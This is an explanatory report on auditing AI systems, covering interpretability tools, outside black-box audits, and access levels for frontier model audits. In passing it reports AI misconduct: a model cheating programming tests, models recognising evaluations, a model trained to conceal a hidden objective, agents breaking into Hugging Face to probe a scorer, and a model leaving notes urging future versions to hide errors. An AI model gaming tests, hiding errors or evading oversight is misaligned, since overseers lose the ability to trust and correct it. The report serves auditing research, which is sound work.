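Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.6. Customers receive text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but no activations. If Anthropic publishes a feature or an NLA passage from Claude, outsiders can't rerun the analysis, try another layer or look for examples that Anthropic left out. Studying an open model is a weak substitute, because the failed replications suggest that findings may not carry over. A bank that wanted to inspect its own loan model would have to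 choose one with open weights or persuade the vendor to give an assessor access.

### Finding harmful requests and planted behaviours

Comparisons with simpler methods have lowered researchers' high hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, tested SAEs on other tasks, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, calls further work on SAEs reasonable but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great.

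These results count against using SAEs to detect a known problem, where probes have a natural advantage because they are trained on labelled examples of it. SAEs might still help when nobody knows what to look for, but that depends on whether their features match the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In its tests on artificial data whose true features were known, SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. In the two-number example, the SAE used one direction because that gave a smaller sparsity penalty, but the activation could equally have come from two separate concepts.

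*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such tools help an investigator. The team planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One version always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model using chat and at most one other tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

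| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words the tool chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering works inside the model, adding a direction to its activations that should make its answers more honest. In practice, the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions. None of the three best tools looks inside the model.

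Other internal tools helped in some cases. On one version of a model with planted scepticism about regulating AI, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But the investigator found it in 15 attempts with each of two tools that work from outside the model. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly not to reveal their planted behaviours, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

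The investigator sometimes had good evidence and still missed the right answer. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE feature pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent or an experienced person might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

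NLAs came out after AuditBench and have done better on a different task. Anthropic had built the target model for an earlier contest between human teams, giving it one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA mainly helped the auditor see what connected the odd habits, and didn't significantly increase the number it found. Together, the two studies suggest that looking inside a model helps more with explaining strange behaviour than with finding it.

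### Whether readable text removes the need for expertise

Anthropic introduced NLAs as a method that, unlike earlier ones, "does speak for itself". The claim has some merit. A loan officer could read an NLA passage about the manager's note without knowing what a matrix is, but she would not understand an attribution graph.

But she would not know whether to believe it, because NLA passages contain many false statements. One passage about a rhyme involving a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, about a text on Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They also found that deleting true statements tended to make the second copy's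 reproduction worse than deleting false ones did, but not consistently enough to judge a single statement.

Anyone can catch an invented quotation by comparing the passage with the prompt. Checking a statement about the model's own processing, such as "the model expects the manager to object", takes an experiment because there is no text to compare it with. Some experiments are easy. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" took only a good idea and the ability to rerun the model, and a loan officer could remove the manager's note in the same way. But confirming the account of the rigged tool took an attribution graph, and explaining the Russian replies took access to the training data.

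The choice of layer also affects what an NLA's text reveals. In the model with the hidden motive, text from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular odd habits but not the motive. Text from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle did mention the motive. Both NLAs produced fluent paragraphs, so a reader with only the later layer's text would have had no hint that anything was missing.

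People therefore do not need mathematics to read the output of text-producing tools, but someone must still choose where to look, recognise which claims need checking and design the checks. Nanda similarly expects the Jacobian lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he thinks almost no existing interpretability technique could meet a higher standard.

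### Relying on it for public assurance

The best argument for using interpretability to reassure the public is that it can reveal what a model's outputs and written reasoning leave out. A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic used NLAs and found signs of this recognition in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, in which the model never mentioned being tested. It found the same signs in less than 1% of real conversations. Including these numbers in a system card would help readers judge its other results.

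Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure indirectly. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the signs of recognition fell or stayed the same. They consider the measure suitable for comparing tests, but caution that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model recognises 20% of them.

A developer might also want to report that it looked inside a model and found nothing wrong. That deserves little weight at present. Take an assessor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden motive. She uses an auditor that finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. Her estimate should fall only to 17.5%:

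(0.2 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) = 0.175

With a 58% success rate, the best in AuditBench, it would fall to about 9.5%. Repeated attempts would lower it further if their mistakes were independent, but attempts with the same tool probably miss the same things. The AuditBench figure is also based on lenient scoring, because an attempt counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten.

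A positive finding can be much more useful, provided someone confirms it by other means. The Russian replies led researchers to faulty training data, which people can read and a company can fix. But only the developer of a closed model and the people it gives access to can do this work, so the public has to trust them to report what they find.

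## Testing a system from outside, by researchers and ordinary users

Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a closed model, but anyone can question a public chatbot or upload photographs to an image service and study the outputs. This kind of audit needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, so the developer doesn't have to agree to it or even know about it.

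### Five methods

Christian Sandvig and colleagues classified outside audits in 2014, and Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, build on their list. These are the main methods that need no permission:

| Method | Inputs | Steps | Skill and cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | Questions or images with known right answers | Send each one, save the answers, score them by a rule fixed in advance | Some programming and statistics, and a fee per query | How often the system fails on inputs like these |
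| Paired inputs | Two versions of each input that differ in one attribute | Send both and count the pairs with different outcomes | The same, plus care that nothing else differs | Whether the attribute changes the outcome |
| Test accounts | Invented users with chosen profiles or habits | Build up a history for each account, then compare what each receives | Weeks of setting up, and a risk of bans | Whether the system treats these profiles differently |
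| Donated data | Real users' conversations or search results | Recruit donors, get their consent, remove personal details, analyse the rest | Collection software, secure storage and knowledge of privacy law | What happened to these donors |
| User reports | Complaints and examples | Collect them, sort them and try to reproduce them | Little money but a lot of reading | That a failure exists, though not how common it is |

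Paired inputs give the clearest evidence of discrimination. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the language model that the bank uses for loan files favours men. She buys access to the same model and prepares 500 files, each in two versions, one with an applicant called Anna and one with an applicant called Adam. The model makes the same recommendation for both applicants in 470 pairs, refuses only Anna in 22, and refuses only Adam in 8. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. She should use many names, because one name may also suggest an age or a social class. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so she should send some identical files twice to estimate how often the recommendations would differ by chance.

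Her result applies to the model with her instructions. The bank may use different instructions, and she can't test the bank's own system in this way because each query would be a false loan application.

Test accounts suit systems that respond to a person's history, such as recommender systems. Researchers can also hire people as testers, as one team did to check whether online shops showed different customers different prices. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that lets ordinary web users run such a test themselves by changing personal attributes and watching how the recommendations change.

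Donated conversations show how people use a system in practice, which invented test questions may not resemble. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting language model conversations within a community, together with what each person wanted and whether they thought they got it. Because donors are volunteers, their conversations may not be typical.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the assessor sends a model 300 risky questions and every answer is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. She wants the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

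(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no failures, it gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate could also be zero, and she can't tell from this test which it is. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need three million scored trials with no failures.

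Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn that people have wrongly treated the 3 in the formula as a limit on the number of events in future trials. At a true failure rate of 1%, a second run of 300 questions would produce three failures on average, and four or more about 35% of the time.

The limit also assumes that the assessor would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim of "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the assessor's scoring catches only half of the bad answers, her limit doubles to 2%.

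The limit also depends on the questions being independent. If her 300 questions are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, she has in effect run ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26%. If the developer replaced the model after 150 questions, only the other 150 tested the current version, so the limit for that version is 2%. If the developer replaced it the day after she finished, she has no limit for the current version.

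The limit also doesn't apply to questions unlike those she asked. People in distress may write long, rambling messages over several days, while test questions tend to be short and direct. A test through the API may also miss what happens in a consumer app, as Anthropic's self-harm results showed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, offer a partial way round the shortage of trials. They estimate the probability that each question produces a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A question that the model answers badly once in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.001, even though it would almost certainly pass an ordinary test. They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions brings the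 logarithm of the highest probability closer to zero by roughly the same proportion.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. Their base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the logarithm has moved a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, it will be −1.33 for the worst question in 10,000 and −0.89 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.13. An assessor who has seen only rare failures can therefore predict that some user will find a question that works fairly often.

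Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on luck because they use only the ten highest probabilities, and they assume that real users ask the same kind of question as the tester. Most of the experiments also used probabilities taken directly from the model. An outsider who receives only text would have to ask each question many times, which costs much more.

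### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside audit, tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini had earlier noticed that a face-analysis program didn't detect her face unless she wore a white mask. The study tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ through the public services that the companies sold to app developers.

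They first needed suitable photographs, because existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The products made these errors:

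| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Almost none of this shows in the overall figures. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included people of all skin types. They found the same pattern there, but couldn't tell whether the errors were caused by skin colour itself or by something that goes with it, such as face shapes that were rare in the training data.

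The companies received the results privately in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. All three released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen to 1.5 points at Microsoft and 3.6 at Face++, but was still 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Naming several rivals together probably put pressure on each to improve. However, Amazon's and Kairos's rates of progress are unknown because nobody had measured them earlier.

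IBM repeated the test and measured an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Without a second measurement, readers would have had little reason to question IBM's figure. The improvement was also narrow. A later government study of 189 algorithms for matching faces, a different task, found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

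### Journalists test four chatbots

The 2025 review of chatbots' news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC was also an outside audit. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters put a common set of questions to the consumer versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. They scored the answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, among other things. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other chatbot.

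The review depended far more on people who knew the news in each country than on programmers. Newsrooms compete with chatbots for readers, so they have an interest in the result, but anyone who doubts the result can put similar questions to the chatbots. The answers date from a few weeks in the early summer of 2025, so repeating the review would test newer models.

### What ordinary users notice

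Specialists test for problems they have thought of. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After the launch, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a problem no one on the team had looked for.

Twitter had tested its photo-cropping software for bias before using it. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Thousands of others joined in. One person placed Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. These users were comparing paired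 inputs, although few of them had any relevant training. Twitter agreed to rely less on the software and give users more control over cropping.

One example is enough to show a fault when the output should never occur, as when Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas. Other complaints need a comparison. A technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. That was a good reason to investigate, but one couple's case is not enough to show that a lender disadvantages women. New York's financial regulator examined the lender's data and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

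Small businesses suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on its forums and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. On Booking.com, guests noticed that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher who had noticed the same thing confirmed it with a formal audit, and the company later lowered the minimum to 1. An engineer told people testing Twitter's cropping software that it did not use face recognition, which ruled out some of their explanations.

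Users can therefore notice that something seems wrong, and specialists can add systematic comparisons, statistics and knowledge of how the system works. These roles sometimes overlap, as several of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected began with researchers who happened to be using a product. The team found its cases through news and social media, so it probably missed most complaints that got little public attention.

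In 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues built a tool that lets one person do much of a specialist's work. The user rates a small sample of online comments for toxicity. Software predicts how she would rate thousands more and shows her where she would disagree with the system being tested. She looks for patterns in these disagreements and writes a report with examples. In a trial, 17 people without technical training audited Perspective, Google's comment-rating system. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention, such as veiled insults that the system missed and slurs that it penalised even when the targeted group had reclaimed them. *MonitrLLM* cites the work as evidence that people without technical training can lead large investigations if they have help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence.

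Companies often recruit testers through crowdwork sites, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai'i, notes that this may not produce the best results. For example, a paid tester who has never been to Hawai'i is unlikely to notice an error about its history.

### Terms of service and legal risk

Many companies' terms forbid automated queries, fake accounts and attempts to get round safeguards, but an outside audit may need all of these. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and others challenged the law because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the act. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's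 account.

In 2021, Facebook banned researchers at New York University who were using donated data to study political advertising. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. A ban can interrupt a study of a language model, and the developer may have changed the model before the researchers can ask their remaining questions. Researchers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of the model, where the developer offers one, and by saving the date and full text of every answer.

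In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. The first is to take no legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The second is to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, perhaps by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for the researchers. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for biased loan recommendations might not count as security research.

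### Data access in the European Union

European law gives some researchers a right to data that no number of queries would produce. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It provides two routes:

- Researchers can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts, if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They need not belong to a university.
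- Vetted researchers can also request internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, show that they need the data to study risks to society, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator approves the request and passes it to the company. Detailed rules for this route took effect in October 2025.

Researchers could use the second route to learn how many people saw a given recommendation, which test accounts cannot show. But the law covers social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It applies to a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot is part of a designated service, and it doesn't apply to the bank's loan model.

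### Security objections

Developers have good reason to be cautious about outside testing. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, so if developers promise not to ban researchers, criminals could claim to be researchers. Anyone who reads a published method for defeating safeguards can use it. Large numbers of automated queries may also come from a competitor that wants to copy the model.

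Supporters of legal protection reply that criminals already ignore the terms of service, so strict terms mainly deter honest researchers. Registering researchers before a study would separate most of them from criminals, and notifying a company privately first, as Gender Shades did, gives it time to fix a fault before others learn of it. The Digital Services Act similarly lets a company ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but the company must propose another way to provide suitable data.

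The objections are strongest for tests that try to extract dangerous information, where vetting researchers in advance seems justified. They are weak for most tests of bias or accuracy. For example, sending a model 500 pairs of invented loan files endangers nobody, and a developer that bans someone for doing so is mainly protecting its own reputation.

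## Audits with access to the developer's systems

An assessor can test whether a model treats loan applicants named Anna and Adam alike by sending it 500 pairs of invented loan files. But she needs the vendor to give her access to its internal systems and records to find out what data the model was trained on, whether the vendor already knew of a problem, or how the vendor's unreleased models behave.

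*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes such audits for the companies that build the most advanced models. It argues that publishing more would not be enough, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor would read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others could rely on, as accountants do with a company's books.

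### From scope to expiry

Suppose the vendor of the loan model invites an assessor to check its claim that men and women with similar finances get similar scores. The audit would run roughly as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a scope, meaning the claims, the versions of the model and the period that the audit covers. If the assessor looked only at the model, she would miss the bank's choice of cut-off. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by one component.
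2. The vendor gives her access to the model, its training records and its own test results.
3. She runs tests, reads records and interviews staff. An engineer may mention a problem that nobody wrote down.
4. She writes up her findings, how confident she is in each, and what she could not check.
5. The vendor corrects factual errors, such as a column of data that she misread. It should have no say over her conclusions.
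6. She publishes a report, perhaps a summary with confidential parts removed, while the vendor's board gets the full text. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.
7. The findings expire when the system changes enough to make them unreliable.

Assessors sometimes review the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. OpenAI had tested whether a criminal could retrain the models to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's method and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected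 the rest. A review like this costs much less than a new experiment, but the assessors depend on results that the developer produced.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to expire automatically when one of them fails, which for a language model could be within days. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover anything that changes from day to day. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring the system after the audit ends.

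### The model, information about it, and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of access: access to the model, information about the model, and time to work on it. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and lets the assessor see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each word. This can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An assessor who sees only text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If she can see the word probabilities, she can write the answer out, run the model over it once and multiply the probabilities to find how likely the model is to give that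 answer. She still has to think of the answer first, and the model could give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

Information about the model includes its training data and safeguards, how the developer deploys it, and internal test results. If the loan vendor's own tests had found odd scores for self-employed women, an assessor who knew this would examine those scores first.

When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version. It also received the model's original chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR therefore knew much more about the model than an ordinary customer does, but this is still black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition, because the model writes its chain of thought as output.

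Time is often the scarcest of the three. The figures below come from Charnock and colleagues, miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects testing dates, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

| Model | Assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Less than a week |
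| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Four business days |

UK AISI, a government body, received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before Anthropic released the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, reduced the scope of its assessment of Astra and got four business days instead of the agreed five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

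With more time, assessors can design tests specific to the model, fix faults in their software and repeat surprising results. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Deeper access to the model can't fully make up for a short schedule, because techniques that use its internals take time to set up.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. They match each level to a phrase in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

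| Level | What the developer provides | What the assessor can do | When it may be suitable | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Find some vulnerabilities and give basic assurance | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Aim tests better and draw out more of what the model can do | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
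| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Probably make the most accurate assessment of risk | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

An assessor needs more skill at each higher level. At AL1, she mainly has to write good test questions and score the answers. At AL2, she also has to analyse probabilities. At AL3, she needs engineers who can retrain a model and study its activations.

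Under the Code, any of its three phrases counts as "appropriate", so on this reading a developer could comply by providing black-box access and very little information. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards may change.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to measure how confident we can be in an audit's conclusions. They envision auditors having access to far more than the model, including training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and records of the company's computing use.

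| Level | What the developer must open up | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | About as much as in the best current assessments | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | How well the company as a whole manages risk |
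| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The same, with greater confidence |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose deliberate concealment | Checks whether the company is deceiving her | That no deception large enough to matter has taken place |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to make them feasible.

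AAL-4 is very hard to achieve because the loan vendor could hand the assessor a fair model and sell the bank a different one. The assessor could compare the two files, but she would still need to know that the vendor had shown her the file the bank uses and that no third model exists. Computing records might help, because training another model uses processors and electricity that somebody has to account for.

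The example also shows that an audit can rate high on one scale and low on the other. An assessor with the weights and full documentation has AL3 access, but if she takes the vendor's word that these are the weights in use, her audit may be no better than AAL-1.

Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. That's a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it gives them no obvious motive to describe two of their four levels as out of reach.

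### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that tested how well auditors did with different levels of access. The researchers gave a model a secret aim of doing whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the software that grades answers during training.

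The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed faults in this software, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these faults and trained it to conceal its aim. The model also exploited faults it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a set of separate habits.

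Four teams who did not know the model's aim had three days to investigate. Three could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts meant to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth could only question the model through an API, and it failed to find the aim.

This result is consistent with the case for deep access, but four teams is a small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the same three teams had both.

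The training data probably helped a lot. It included the invented documents, so a team that searched for the right words could find the model's supposed motives written out. Without the training data, Anthropic's AI auditors later found the same model's motive in at most 15% of attempts, though they may be worse at this than people. A commercial developer's training data is much larger, and if a model acquired a bad aim by accident, there might be no document that spelled it out.

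The kind of black-box access also mattered. In follow-up work, researchers who already knew the answer got the model to reveal it by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Many public chatbots don't allow this, so a developer could help assessors considerably by offering a more flexible API, without giving them the weights.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident gives a better idea of what investigators can do in a real company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

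The investigators had far too much to read. According to METR's August report, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, while acknowledging that these had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that the investigators lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

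They did conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. No outsider with only black-box access could have learned this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's private records. But the conclusion depends on how well AI agents read those records, so it deserves less confidence than one might expect from six days inside the company.

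### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's first partner is the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from the company's terms as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

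| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, some staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
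| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

For Apollo's assessment, six people will spend four months checking four claims, one of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This claim is worth checking because OpenAI earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will receive results from training runs, including the reasoning the model wrote and the rewards it got. It can therefore look for episodes in which a model worked against its instructions and got a high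 reward, which nobody could discover by questioning the finished model.

Four months is also far longer than assessors usually get before a release. Transluce has six weeks, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to another study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before the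 conversation goes far. An engineer with doubts about a training run might well keep quiet under those conditions.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

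The narrow scope seems a bigger weakness than the missing Slack access. Each assessor examines a few claims, and METR's work covers a single training run. Mowshowitz notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Together, the assessments therefore lack the company-wide view that distinguishes AAL-2, even though some of the access goes deeper than before. Goodfire's work may not count as an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to debug and improve their models, so it is closer to ordinary contract work.

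### Laws and pledges that call for audits

Few developers have had a legal duty to give auditors access. The EU's AI Act recommends that developers of large models use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. The Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. Illinois's SB 315, however, provides for compulsory audits, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would also require them.

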